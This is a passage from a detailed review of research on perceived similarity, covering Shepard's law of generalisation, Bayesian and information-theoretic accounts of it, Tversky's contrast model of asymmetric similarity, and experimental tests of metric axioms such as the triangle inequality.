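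Hong notes a third case, in which regions that are long on one attribute tend to be short on the other. The exponent in Minkowski's formula then falls below 1, and the resulting distances violate the triangle inequality. Shepard's theory therefore gives a metric only if the extents of natural kinds on the two attributes are uncorrelated or positively correlated. That is a claim about the world, and nobody can settle it by studying the geometry of perception.

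### Generalising without a space

In 2001 Tenenbaum and Griffiths restated the theory so that it no longer needs a space. The learner considers candidate sets, each of which might be the set of things with the consequence. After seeing an example x, the learner gives each candidate h a probability P(h | x). The chance that another example y also has the consequence is the sum of these probabilities over the candidates that include y. If the candidates are ranges on a line and no position is favoured, this is Shepard's theory.

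Tenenbaum and Griffiths also changed Shepard's assumption about where examples come from. In Shepard's version, the first stimulus just happens to fall inside the region. Tenenbaum and Griffiths argued that people often assume an example was chosen from the set, as when a teacher illustrates a concept. A set of size |h| then produces any particular member with probability 1/|h|, and n particular examples with probability 1/|h|ⁿ, so smaller sets gain an advantage that grows with each example.

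This explains why more examples can reduce generalisation. If the healthy examples are 30, 50 and 60, the narrowest range that covers them is 30 units long, and a range 10 units longer is (30/40)³, or 0.42, times as likely to have produced them. If the examples are 60, 61 and 62, the narrowest range is 2 units long, and a range 10 units longer is (2/12)³, or about 0.005, times as likely to have produced them. The doctor should therefore be much less willing to call 70 healthy in the second case, even though all three examples are at least as close to 70 as any in the first. A model that only adds up an exponential gradient around each example has trouble explaining this.

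Candidate sets don't have to be ranges. Suppose a computer has a secret rule for accepting numbers from 1 to 100, and the only candidates are "even", "multiple of 3", "multiple of 5" and "multiple of 10". The number 60 satisfies all four rules, and 50 satisfies all but "multiple of 3". If the rules that fit an accepted number are equally likely, someone who knows that the computer accepts 60 should give 50 a 3/4 chance of being accepted, while someone who knows that it accepts 50 should be certain that it accepts 60. If smaller sets get more weight, as follows from the argument about examples, the chance of 50 given 60 rises to about 0.85, and the chance of 60 given 50 is still 1.

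Generalisation is therefore asymmetric here, so no symmetric distance can reproduce it. The formula is also a special case of Tversky's earlier formula for similarity, which compares the features two things share with the features only one of them has. In the Bayesian version, each candidate set acts as a feature. Generalisation from x to y is the total weight of the shared features divided by the total weight of x's features, so features that only y has make no difference. Ranges on a line give symmetric results because, when no position is favoured, every point belongs to equally many ranges of each size.

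Tversky had left the weights of features open. The Bayesian version predicts that, other things being equal, features belonging to fewer objects weigh more. Tenenbaum and Griffiths supported this with an analysis of people's similarity judgements of the digits 0 to 9, which had grouped the digits into eight overlapping clusters such as "powers of two" and "large numbers". The weight of a cluster correlated at −0.83 with the number of digits in it. But the theory does not determine which sets people consider. "Multiples of ten except 20 and 70" is a smaller set than "multiples of ten", so the theory favours it unless its prior probability is very low. Tenenbaum and Griffiths also left open whether the judged similarity of y to x depends on generalising from x to y, from y to x, or on a mixture of both.

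### Other explanations of the exponential

Chater and Vitányi replaced perceptual distance with the length of the shortest computer program that turns the description of one item into that of the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart pixel by pixel but close on this measure, because a short program can swap black and white. They proved that the exponential law holds for this distance with probability approaching 1 for randomly chosen, complex items. No program can compute the distance in general, so their result is an idealisation and does not predict particular confusions.

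Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, starts from the limits of perception. He treats it as a channel that can carry only so much information and that keeps the expected cost of errors as low as it can. Let c(x, y) be the cost of perceiving x as y. For such a channel, Shepard's measure of generalisation is

g(x, y) = exp{ −(k/2) [ c(x, y) + c(y, x) − c(x, x) − c(y, y) ] },

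where k is a positive number that depends on the channel's capacity. If the cost is symmetric, and zero when perception is correct, this becomes exp(−k·c(x, y)). The law then has Shepard's form, with cost in place of distance. The derivation never uses the triangle inequality.

Sims fitted this model to nine identification experiments, with stimuli including tastes, musical timbres and patterns of vibration on the skin, and found nearly perfect exponential gradients. These fits are weak evidence, because he estimated the costs from the same confusions that the gradients describe. His prediction about noise was a more demanding test. In a 1955 experiment, people identified spoken consonants through six levels of noise, and the model closely predicted the steepness of the gradient at each level without further adjustment. In another experiment, people identified the loudness of tones for money.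 When overestimates cost them more than underestimates, the inferred cost of errors became asymmetric too. Sims also obtained an exponential gradient from JPEG image compression by treating its altered pixel values as confusions. JPEG does not infer what kind of thing an image shows, so an exponential gradient alone is poor evidence for Shepard's explanation.

Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that the exponential gradient follows from shift invariance alone. Adding a constant to every distance multiplies every value of exp(−d) by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Frank reasons that if a perceptual scale has no natural zero, the gradient must have this property, and the details of any particular psychological theory are unnecessary.

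### Bees and photographs

Most of Shepard's evidence came from re-analysing data on small sets of simple stimuli. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, tested the law on bees generalising over places. Their gradients were exponential for both the distance from a landmark and the direction to it. Cheng took the scales for distance and direction from theory, whereas Shepard derived his by scaling the responses themselves, so the shape of the bees' gradients is a more independent test of the law.

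Alvarez reports the same pattern in *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, using a task without right answers. People made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the chance that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

The largest test, reported in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023), used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. It combined 214,200 similarity ratings for pairs of pictures, collected in an earlier study, with 390,819 new judgements of generalisation from 2,406 people in the United States. For the new judgements, participants saw two pictures, were told that the animal, fruit or vegetable in one had a made-up enzyme, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the other was to have it too.

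The researchers placed each set of pictures in a four-dimensional Euclidean space using ordinal scaling. They then fitted four kinds of curve to the relation between distance and judgement. The table gives the share of variance that each curve explained across individual pairs of pictures.

| Judgements | Exponential | Straight line | Quadratic | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
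| Similarity, fruits | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Similarity, vegetables | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Generalisation, animals | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Generalisation, fruits | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Generalisation, vegetables | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The flexible curve could take almost any smooth shape and still barely improved on the exponential, so an exponential describes these data well. But a quadratic did equally well for animals and nearly as well elsewhere. For generalisation, which is what the law is about, even a straight line came within about two percentage points. The variance explained was low largely because the data were noisy. Each pair had only about nine ratings, and random halves of the vegetable generalisation data correlated at only 0.19. Averaging pairs at similar distances removed most of this noise, and the exponential then explained about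 99% of the variance in the similarity data.

The fitted curve was also more flexible than Shepard's, because it added a constant to the exponential. For vegetables the constant was 0.38, so generalisation levelled off well above zero, perhaps because people thought that any two vegetables might share an enzyme. The correlation between similarity and generalisation was 0.71 for animals, but only 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Because the maps were all Euclidean, the study did not test the part of the law about city-block distance.

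Chater and Vitányi warned in 2003 that several functions can look alike over the range of distances in an experiment. They knew of nobody who had used modern model-comparison methods on confusion data to distinguish an exponential from a power law, under which generalisation is proportional to a negative power of distance.

### Bell-shaped gradients

The most persistent evidence against the law came from the psychologist Robert Nosofsky. He had people identify and categorise stimuli, scaled their confusions, and found that similarity followed a Gaussian, exp(−d²), rather than the law's exponential, exp(−d). He stressed this result in a reply to Daniel Ennis (Nosofsky, 1988). Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, also observed that experimental gradients are often Gaussian. For very similar stimuli, the exponential falls steeply with distance while the Gaussian stays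 nearly flat. At a distance of 0.1, the exponential has fallen to 0.90 and the Gaussian only to 0.99. At a distance of 2, the exponential is at 0.14 and the Gaussian at 0.02.

Shepard replied that Gaussian gradients arise when people have trouble telling the stimuli apart, or when the test comes after a delay. The same stimulus then produces a slightly different impression each time, and this noise rounds off the peak of the exponential. Ennis derived how perceptual noise would combine with Shepard's kind of generalisation.

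For example, suppose generalisation is exp(−d), where d is the distance between two impressions on a line, and noise shifts the difference between them by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over the noise, generalisation at true distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 is 94%, 77% and 39% of its peak, compared with 61%, 37% and 14% without noise. The noisy curve starts flat and then steepens, like a Gaussian, but its tail is still nearly exponential.

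Attributing Gaussian curves to noise is a reasonable defence of the law. The theory cannot explain a flat peak without it, because ranges of unknown size cannot produce one. But the defence also makes the law harder to refute, since any Gaussian result can be explained this way. Measuring independently how well people can tell the stimuli apart would help to decide such cases. Noise also affects the second part of the law. Hong notes that for very similar stimuli, the diamond-shaped contours of equal generalisation, which indicate city-block distance, become ellipses.

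Other theories explain both the exponential and the Gaussian shape without treating one as a distortion of the other. Staddon and Reid proposed that a simple diffusion process might underlie both. In Sims's model, the shape depends on the penalty for errors. If the penalty is the squared difference between two stimuli, generalisation is exponential in the penalty and Gaussian in the difference.

Adversarial perturbations are usually small, so they fall in the range where the exponential is least certain. If two images have a measured similarity of 0.99, their distance is 0.01 under the exponential rule but 0.1 under the Gaussian rule. The Gaussian rule, like the rule distance = 1 − similarity, can satisfy the triangle inequality where the exponential rule violates it. For example, pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 give distances of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.36 under the exponential rule, but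 0.32, 0.32 and 0.60 under the Gaussian rule.

### Why a good fit does not test the axioms

Shepard plotted all his gradients against distance, and his analysis ensures that this distance is a metric before anyone fits a curve. Two of the metric axioms follow from how he defined his measure g. It multiplies the two directions of confusion, so g(i, j) always equals g(j, i), and it equals 1 for any stimulus paired with itself. Marjieh and colleagues used the same formula for their generalisation data. For a few pictures, people had rated generalisation to the identical picture lower than to a different one, which violates minimality. The researchers attributed this to noise and set generalisation from every picture to itself at 1.

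Scaling then supplies the triangle inequality, because distances on any such map satisfy it. Suppose dissimilarity is −ln g, and is 1 between a and b, 1 between b and c, and 5 between a and c. These values violate the inequality, since 5 is more than 1 + 1. Ordinal scaling can still place the three on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The order of the distances matches the order of the data, so the stress is zero and the map looks perfect. The violation now appears in the shape of the generalisation gradient, which falls from 0.37 at distance 1 to 0.007 at distance 2, where the exponential would give 0.14.

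The shape of a gradient therefore gives some indirect information about the triangle inequality. If it is exponential, −ln g is proportional to distance on the map and obeys the inequality as closely as the data fit the curve. If it is Gaussian, −ln g is proportional to squared distance. For three equally spaced points on a line, the dissimilarity between the two end points is then four times that between neighbours, which violates the inequality, although the square roots of the dissimilarities satisfy it. But distance on the map is a metric in both cases, and only leftover stress and scatter around the curve could show that no metric fits.

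Few studies have tested the law without assuming a Euclidean space. Chater and Vitányi cite one from 1974, in which James Cunningham and Shepard re-analysed Rothkopf's Morse code confusions with a method that assumes only the metric axioms. The gradient had much the same shape as in the earlier analysis. Its shape therefore does not seem to result from placing the signals in a Euclidean space, but the method still assumes symmetry and the triangle inequality.

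## Are judgements of similarity symmetric?

Most of the methods described so far assume that similarity is symmetric, so they could not have revealed an asymmetry. Tversky tested for one directly, using drawings and letters as well as words.

### Figures and letters

Tversky made 16 pairs of geometric figures in which one figure should stand out more than the other, a property he called salience. In eight pairs, the more salient figure had better form. In the other eight, the two figures had about equally good form, but the more salient one was more complex. He showed 69 students each pair side by side and asked whether they would rather say that the left figure was similar to the right one or the reverse. For every pair, most students preferred to say that the less salient figure was similar to the more salient one.

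Two further groups of 67 students rated on a 20-point scale how similar the left figure was to the right one. Both groups saw the same pairs, but with left and right swapped. Average ratings were higher when the less salient figure was compared to the more salient one (t(15) = 2.94). The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error. With 16 pairs, a value this far from zero would occur about once in a hundred experiments if there were no asymmetry.

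The effect was reliable but small. Tversky reports t values rather than average ratings, but the size of the effect relative to the variation between people can be estimated from them. In each set of eight pairs, the average asymmetry was about a quarter of the standard deviation between people. If the scores are normally distributed, about 60% of people leaned in the predicted direction, compared with 50% if there were no asymmetry. This may understate the effect, because each person rated each pair in only one direction, which makes individual scores noisy.

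The letter experiment did not depend on the wording of a question. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed two block letters on a noisy screen for about a millisecond each, 630 milliseconds apart, and 32 people pressed a key to say whether the letters were identical. In each set of ten trials, one letter was the standard, which people knew in advance. It appeared once with each of the seven other letters and three times with itself. Some letters contain others, as E contains F, and Tversky assumed that the containing letter is more salient. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard (t(31) = 4.41).

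This is the best visual evidence for asymmetry in Tversky's paper. A preference for naming E can't explain the result, because nobody had to name a letter. But in a flash this short, people probably miss lines that are there more often than they see lines that aren't. Someone who expects an E and sees an F may reasonably suspect that they missed a line. Seeing an E when expecting an F is better evidence that the letters differ, because the extra line is less likely to be a mistake. This could make the errors asymmetric even if E and F looked equally similar in both directions.

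### Countries, Morse code and prototypes

In Tversky's best-known example, 66 of 69 students preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries in opposite directions, and average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first (t(20) = 2.92). The asymmetry was about a quarter of the standard deviation between people. When two groups of 23 rated how different the countries were, the asymmetry reversed as expected, and ratings were higher when the more prominent country came first.

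In Rothkopf's Morse code data, Tversky compared the two orders of each pair of signals that differed in length. In 336 of the 555 pairs, people answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first, and in 181 they did so less often. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points, and it was 4.7 points for the 195 pairs in which the longer signal contained the shorter one. A 1967 experiment by Myron Wish with patterns of three tones found a difference of 5.9 points. The 31-point gap between the two orders of B and D is therefore far from typical.

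These experiments establish that order matters, but they give weaker support to Tversky's explanation of why. Neither experimenter had designated one signal as the standard. Tversky inferred from the direction of the asymmetry that people were comparing the first signal to the second, so he could not also use the direction to test his theory.

Tversky also cites experiments from 1975 by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch on prototypes, the best examples of a category. Her prototypes were pure colours, multiples of ten, and vertical, horizontal or diagonal lines. She fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place a second item at a distance that showed how far apart the two felt. They placed an off-red closer to a fixed pure red than they placed the pure red to a fixed off-red, and did the same with lines and numbers. Rosch attributed this to the special role of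 prototypes. Tversky thought that any difference in salience would be enough to produce the asymmetry, even between two distorted versions of the same form.

### The contrast model

To explain these results, Tversky described each item as a set of features instead of a point in a space. Let A be the features of a and B the features of b. Then A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. His contrast model is

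S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where f measures the salience of a set of features, and θ, α and β are weights that cannot be negative. Shared features increase similarity and unshared ones reduce it. In the question "how similar is a to b?", a is the subject and b is the referent.

Subtracting the similarity in one direction from that in the other removes the shared features:

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) [f(B − A) − f(A − B)].

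If the salience of a set is the sum of the saliences of its features, the expression in square brackets equals f(B) − f(A). Asymmetry therefore requires both a directional task, so that α and β differ, and one item that is more salient than the other. Tversky assumed that people focus on the subject of a comparison, which makes α larger than β. The less salient item is then more similar to the more salient one than the more salient one is to it.

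Suppose the features of a drawing are its lines, each with a salience of 1. A plain square has four lines, and a square with both diagonals has six. Let θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

- The plain square's similarity to the crossed one is 4 − 0 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.
- The crossed square's similarity to the plain one is 4 − 1 × 2 − 0 = 2.

If the question is "how similar are these two to each other?", neither square is the subject, so the weights should be equal. With both weights at 0.75, the similarity is 2.5 in either direction. The asymmetry also disappears if each square has one diagonal and the two diagonals run in opposite directions. Each square has one line that the other lacks, so the similarity is 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 in both directions, even with unequal weights.

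Making the difference between two pictures smaller does not remove the relative asymmetry. If the two diagonals were faint enough to have a salience of 0.01 each, they would reduce similarity by 0.01 in one direction and 0.02 in the other. According to this model, a slight alteration that only adds something to a picture still counts twice as much in one direction as in the other, while one that replaces features with equally salient ones counts the same in both.

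The model's predictions depend on what counts as a feature, and Tversky acknowledges that every test of the model also tests the choice of features. Badly formed figures are generally more complex than well-formed ones, so counting lines would often have given the opposite prediction for his first eight pairs of drawings. He assumed that good form matters more than complexity. The students' choice of sentence supports this assumption, but that choice may be a habit of speech.

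### Identical pairs

The contrast model also allows violations of minimality. An item shares all its features with itself, so its similarity to itself is θf(A), which is greater for more salient items. In the example, the crossed square has a self-similarity of 6 and the plain one has 4. Tversky proposed a ratio version that divides the shared features by the shared features plus the weighted unshared ones. In that version every item's similarity to itself is 1, so minimality holds, but the similarity between the two squares is still asymmetric, at 0.80 in one direction and 0.67 in the other.

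Corter flashed pairs of letters and asked people whether they were the same, producing some of the clearest data on minimality. In one group, people answered "same" to 88% of pairs of identical Hs but to only 35% of pairs of identical Cs, which violates minimality. The violation can be stronger in naming experiments, where Tversky notes that people often identify an item as some other item more frequently than as itself.

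The contrast model doesn't always correctly predict the direction of these violations. E contains every line of F, so under the model two Es should look more alike than two Fs. But in Corter's data, people answered "same" to 51% of the pairs of Es and 64% of the pairs of Fs.

These failures come from tasks that measure errors, and they don't imply that a letter is at a nonzero distance from itself. C may be hard to see in a brief flash. A defender of metrics can keep every self-distance at zero and let perceptual noise vary between stimuli. But the failures matter for experiments on altered images. If people answer "same" 60% of the time when shown an original and its altered version, the alteration may be easy to see, or people may also answer "same" only 60% of the time when shown two identical copies of that picture.

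### Symmetric similarity with biases

A symmetric similarity can produce asymmetric data if people also favour some items over others. In another of Corter's experiments, a single letter flashed on the screen and people named it by pressing one of six keys. One group took C for E 40% of the time but took E for C only 7% of the time. The similarity-choice model, a standard account of such errors, explains this without asymmetric similarity. The chance of answering i with j is

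p(i, j) = bⱼ s(i, j) / Σₖ bₖ s(i, k),

where s is symmetric, bⱼ is the bias towards response j, and the sum runs over all the available responses. If each letter's similarity to itself is 1, Corter's figures give C and E a similarity of about 0.29 and make the bias towards E about 3.4 times the bias towards C.

Testing this explanation takes at least three letters. With only two, the model can always fit both error rates relative to the correct answers, because it has one similarity and one ratio of biases to adjust. Three letters give six such rates, which the model must fit with only three similarities and two ratios of biases.

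Eric Holman proposed a more general model in 1979, and Nosofsky developed it in 1991. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives it as

p(i, j) = F[ s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j) ],

where p(i, j) is the measured similarity of i to j, F is any increasing function, s is symmetric, and r and c are biases that belong to the individual items. Nosofsky pointed out that Tversky's model is closely related to this one. If salience is additive, the contrast model can be rewritten as

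S(a, b) = −½(θ + α + β) d(a, b) + ½(θ − α + β) f(A) + ½(θ + α − β) f(B),

with d(a, b) = f(A − B) + f(B − A). For the two squares, d is 2 and the formula again gives 3 and 2. The distance d is the total salience of the features that only one item has. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and it is zero only for items with the same features, provided that every feature has some salience. So the best-known alternative to metric models contains a metric, and its asymmetry comes entirely from the two terms for individual items. Nosofsky also found cases of asymmetry that item biases cannot describe.

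Johannesson tried a simpler version with one bias per item. Eight people rated the similarity of nine colours running from magenta through red to orange, in both directions. His model fitted their ratings with an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.216 for a model that averaged the two directions. The comparison somewhat favours his model, because he adjusted it to minimise this error but did not adjust the averages. Pure red was not the most prominent colour, although he had expected it to be, as Rosch's theory suggests.

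### Crowded regions

In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed a geometric explanation of asymmetry. She suggested that people make finer distinctions where there are many similar stimuli, so that dissimilarity is

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + aD(x) + bD(y),

where d is an ordinary distance, D is the density of other stimuli around a point, and a and b are positive weights. If people attend more to x, a is larger than b, and an item in a crowded region is less similar to an isolated one than the reverse. An item's dissimilarity to itself is (a + b)D(x), so minimality fails too. The formula has the same structure as Holman's, with density in place of bias.

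Krumhansl supported the idea that density affects similarity by re-analysing existing data, including Rothkopf's. Signals in crowded parts of the map were confused less often than equally distant signals near its edge. But density is often correlated with other properties, and in one set of digit data it correlated at 0.77 with the number of features that two digits shared. Other researchers re-analysed letter confusions and found that density predicted asymmetry better than features did, but in the opposite direction to the one Krumhansl's model predicts.

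Corter's experiments with near-copies of a target, described earlier, avoid this problem because he changed the density himself. If anything, adding the copies slightly raised the target's rated similarity to the other stimuli, rather than lowering it. Density had an effect only in the naming task, and that effect came from crowding around the letter people answered with, not the letter they saw. These results are strong evidence against density as a general cause of asymmetry, although Corter did not measure the asymmetries themselves.

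### How often asymmetry appears

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's results but at first could not reproduce them. Participants rated pairs of words on a nine-point scale. In the first two experiments, each person rated a pair in only one direction. In the third, each person rated both directions, one immediately after the other. The table gives the average ratings.

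| Experiment | Less prominent compared to more prominent | The reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1: animals only | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| 1: animals mixed with other topics | 4.56 | 4.49 |
| 1: countries only | 5.48 | 5.39 |
| 1: countries mixed with other topics | 5.48 | 5.52 |
| 2: ratings only | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| 2: ratings, then listing features | 5.06 | 5.08 |
| 3: both directions | 4.22 | 3.97 |

Only the last difference, a quarter of a point, was reliable. The first experiment included five of Tversky's own pairs of countries, which showed no asymmetry either. The second involved 261 students, so a lack of participants is an unlikely explanation. Aguilar and Medin also repeated a 1996 study by Richard Catrambone and colleagues that had found asymmetries between familiar and unfamiliar countries. The difference was in the expected direction but was less than a tenth of a point and not significant.

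The design of the third experiment may have caused its result. Participants who rated how similar a zebra is to a skunk, and then how similar a skunk is to a zebra, may have suspected that the answers were supposed to differ.

The students in the second experiment did treat the comparisons as directional. They listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, as Tversky's theory predicts, but this had no effect on their ratings. Prominence was harder to determine than in his studies. The item people called more prominent was often not the one they preferred as the referent, and the two measures were not significantly correlated.

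All of these stimuli were words, so the results are only indirect evidence about images. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* used patches of colour instead. People rated pairs of colours before and after an unrelated task in which some colours appeared ten times more often than others, and their ratings were significantly more asymmetric afterwards. The colours had not changed, so the increase came from people's recent experience of them.

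### Symmetry in triplet judgements

Victor and colleagues tested for symmetry by looking for a circular pattern that no symmetric distance allows, in which b is closer to a than c is, a is closer to c than b is, and c is closer to b than a is.

Three such comparisons can come out in eight ways, and two of them are circular, so random answers would fit a symmetric distance three-quarters of the time. Because each comparison has only a few trials, Victor and colleagues calculate, for each set of three stimuli, the probability that the true preferences are not circular. Their index is the average logarithm of these probabilities. It is 0 when the data certainly fit a symmetric distance and log(3/4), about −0.29, when there are no data.

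They applied the index to three sets of images. Four people judged 25 black-and-white textures and two people judged 24 photographs of faces, ranking eight images at a time by similarity to a reference. Three people picked the odd one out of three grey discs with black or white surrounds. The index was close to zero for all three sets. For textures and faces it was usually above −0.1, which corresponds to a probability of more than 90% for a typical set of three.

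This sounds like good evidence that visual similarity is symmetric, but the test can't detect the kind of asymmetry that Tversky described. Suppose the dissimilarity of a comparison image y from a reference x is d(x, y) + r(x) + c(y), with a symmetric d and any biases at all. The circular pattern then requires

- d(a, b) + r(a) + c(b) < d(a, c) + r(a) + c(c)
- d(c, a) + r(c) + c(a) < d(c, b) + r(c) + c(b)
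- d(b, c) + r(b) + c(c) < d(b, a) + r(b) + c(a)

Adding up the three inequalities gives the same total on both sides, so they can't all be true. Because the contrast model with additive salience has this form, perfectly consistent data from it would pass the test however unequal α and β were.

The odd-one-out data could not have shown a circular pattern either. In these trials, b counts as closer than c to a if people reject c more often than b. A circular pattern would require people to reject c more often than b, b more often than a, and a more often than c, which is impossible. The results for textures and faces do count against more complicated asymmetries that item biases can't explain, at least for the few people tested. But Victor and colleagues show that the test can miss some asymmetries, since four stimuli can violate symmetry even when every three of them pass.

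### Perception or the question?

An asymmetry can appear only if the two items have different roles. For example, one may be the subject of the sentence, appear first, or be fixed to the board. If two pictures appear together and the question is only how alike they look, the comparison has no direction, so it cannot reveal an asymmetry.

When the wording of a sentence determines which item is compared to which, the asymmetry seems to come mostly from language. Nearly everyone in Tversky's study preferred the same order for a sentence comparing North Korea with China, but similarity ratings of countries differed only slightly with order, and in Aguilar and Medin's experiments ratings usually did not differ at all. If perceived similarity were as asymmetric as people's choice of sentence, the ratings should have differed much more.

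The letters and Morse signals are harder to dismiss, because people only had to say whether two things were the same. But one stimulus followed the other, so people had to compare what they saw or heard with a memory or an expectation. The differences of 3 to 6 percentage points may come from this comparison and not from how the stimuli look or sound. Tversky himself thought symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

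For images, asymmetry is more likely to come from the order of presentation than from the images' positions in perceptual space. In their same–different trials, Zhang and colleagues showed the original patch first and the distorted one second, so they measured similarity in only one direction. Distortions often add visible features such as noise or blocky edges, and the contrast model predicts that these features would carry a different weight if the order were reversed.

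## Do judgements of similarity obey the triangle inequality?

The triangle inequality is harder to test than symmetry because it involves adding distances. Tversky's 1977 case against it was a single example adapted from the psychologist William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two islands are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics. But Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If the perceived distance between Jamaica and Russia is greater than the sum of the other two distances, the triangle inequality fails.

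Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia shows that similarity is not transitive, but he did not claim that it refutes the triangle inequality. A metric doesn't require similarity to be transitive. It only limits how dissimilar Jamaica and Russia can be, given how similar each is to Cuba, and Tversky had not measured any of the three similarities. He did conclude that theories of similarity should not treat the triangle inequality as a cornerstone.

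Ratings of the three pairs would not have shown whether the triangle inequality holds. If ratings form an interval scale, adding a constant to all the dissimilarities can remove any violation. Triplet judgements are even weaker evidence, because any symmetric ordering of dissimilarities fits some metric. A test needs an extra assumption that rules out such transformations.

### The corner inequality

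Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, added the assumption of segmental additivity, which means that if b is on the shortest path from a to c, then d(a, b) + d(b, c) = d(a, c). Every Minkowski distance with p of at least 1 has this property, including Euclidean and city-block distance.

To see how this helps, imagine drawings of circles that vary in size, each with a line inside it at some tilt. Plot them on a graph, with size along the bottom and tilt up the side, and pick four:

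- x is small, with an upright line, at the bottom left corner of a rectangle.
- y is large, with an upright line, at the bottom right corner.
- z is large, with a flat line, at the top right corner.
- w is medium-sized, with a line halfway between upright and flat, in the middle of the rectangle.

One route from x to z passes through w and changes both attributes together. The other goes around the corner at y, changing size first and then tilt. If w is on the shortest path from x to z, segmental additivity gives

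d(x, w) + d(w, z) = d(x, z),

and the triangle inequality gives

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

Putting the two together produces the corner inequality:

d(x, w) + d(w, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

For Minkowski distances, w doesn't have to be exactly on the shortest path. Let the rectangle measure A in size and B in tilt, and let w differ from x by s in size and t in tilt. Then d(x, w) is at most s + t, and d(w, z) is at most (A − s) + (B − t). These limits add to A + B, the length of the route around the corner. The corner inequality therefore holds for any w inside the rectangle, so an experimenter doesn't have to find the perceptual midpoint.

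The order of the dissimilarities can be enough to show a violation. Whatever the exact distances, the route from x to z through w is longer than the route through y if d(x, w) > d(x, y) and d(w, z) > d(y, z), or if d(x, w) > d(y, z) and d(w, z) > d(x, y). If neither pattern appears, the order alone cannot establish a violation.

No order-preserving change to the numbers can remove a violation of this kind. One transformation turns any symmetric dissimilarity into a metric by making any two distances between different items add up to more than any third. The result satisfies the triangle inequality but violates segmental additivity.

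### The coincidence effect

Tversky and Gati expected violations because Tversky thought people compare features. In the example, x and y share a tilt, and y and z share a size, but w matches neither x nor z on either attribute. If an exact match makes two things more similar in its own right, the route around the corner will seem shorter than a metric with additive segments allows. This is the coincidence hypothesis, which predicts that two objects that differ on both of two separable attributes will seem more dissimilar than their differences on each attribute imply.

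Suppose people rate x and y as 4 apart, and y and z as 4 apart. If w is midway between x and z, its city-block distance from each is 2 + 2 = 4. That is the largest value any Minkowski distance with p ≥ 1 gives, and Euclidean distance gives 2.83. If people rate w as 5 from both x and z, the corner inequality fails, since 5 + 5 is more than 4 + 4.

Tversky and Gati tested the hypothesis with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, each varying on two separable attributes. People judged similarity or dissimilarity, classified the stimuli, or made inferences from one to another, and the researchers also analysed recognition errors. All the studies supported the hypothesis. The recognition errors are especially useful evidence because they don't depend on how people interpret the word "similar" or use a rating scale.

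The size of the effect depended on how separable the attributes were, how obvious it was that the stimuli varied on two attributes, and how easily people could distinguish the levels of each. This limits what the studies imply for photographs, which rarely vary on two obvious attributes with a few distinct levels. The effect of separability also fits Hyman and Well's finding that judgements of single colour patches, whose lightness and strength of colour are integral, were close to Euclidean.

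Tversky and Gati concluded that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity cannot both hold for separable attributes. They did not show which one is false, and the corner test can't, because it does not use the distance between x and z. If that distance is 7 in the example, the triangle inequality holds, because 7 is less than both 4 + 4 and 5 + 5, but segmental additivity fails for the path through w, because 5 + 5 is more than 7. If the distance is 10, segmental additivity holds for that path, but the triangle inequality fails, because 10 is more than 4 + 4. A defender of metrics can therefore give up segmental additivity, as *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) does with a metric derived from Shepard's law.

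The result is stronger evidence against particular metrics than against metrics in general. It counts against every Minkowski metric on separable attributes, including the city-block distance that Shepard's law assigns to them. City-block distance gives the largest dissimilarity that the corner inequality permits, and people's judgements exceeded it. A Minkowski formula with p below 1 can produce the effect, but it is not a metric. With p = 0.8, the distance from x to w in the example is about 4.76 instead of 4.

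*Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions* (Gati and Tversky, 1982), a companion study, tested other assumptions of geometric models. When 244 high school and undergraduate students judged forms and figures, differences on quantitative attributes enlarged differences on qualitative ones, although geometric models usually assume that each attribute contributes separately. The students also judged two figures to be more similar when both had the same extra attribute. A Minkowski distance can't reproduce this, because adding the same value to both items leaves their difference unchanged. Neither finding tests the triangle inequality, but the effect of the extra attribute supports the idea behind the coincidence hypothesis, that a match increases similarity.

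### Shifting attention

In 1964, Shepard found apparent violations of the triangle inequality using circles that varied in size and in the angle of a single spoke. He suggested that people's attention shifts between these attributes from one comparison to the next. Each judgement could then come from a metric, even though the judgements together do not form one.

For example, suppose people use city-block distance but pay less attention to an attribute when two things match on the other one. Because x and y match in tilt, their difference in size counts for only 80% of its usual value. The distance between x and y is then 3.2 instead of 4, and so is the distance between y and z. But x and z match on neither attribute, so both differences count in full and the distance is 8. This is more than 3.2 + 3.2, so the triangle inequality fails.

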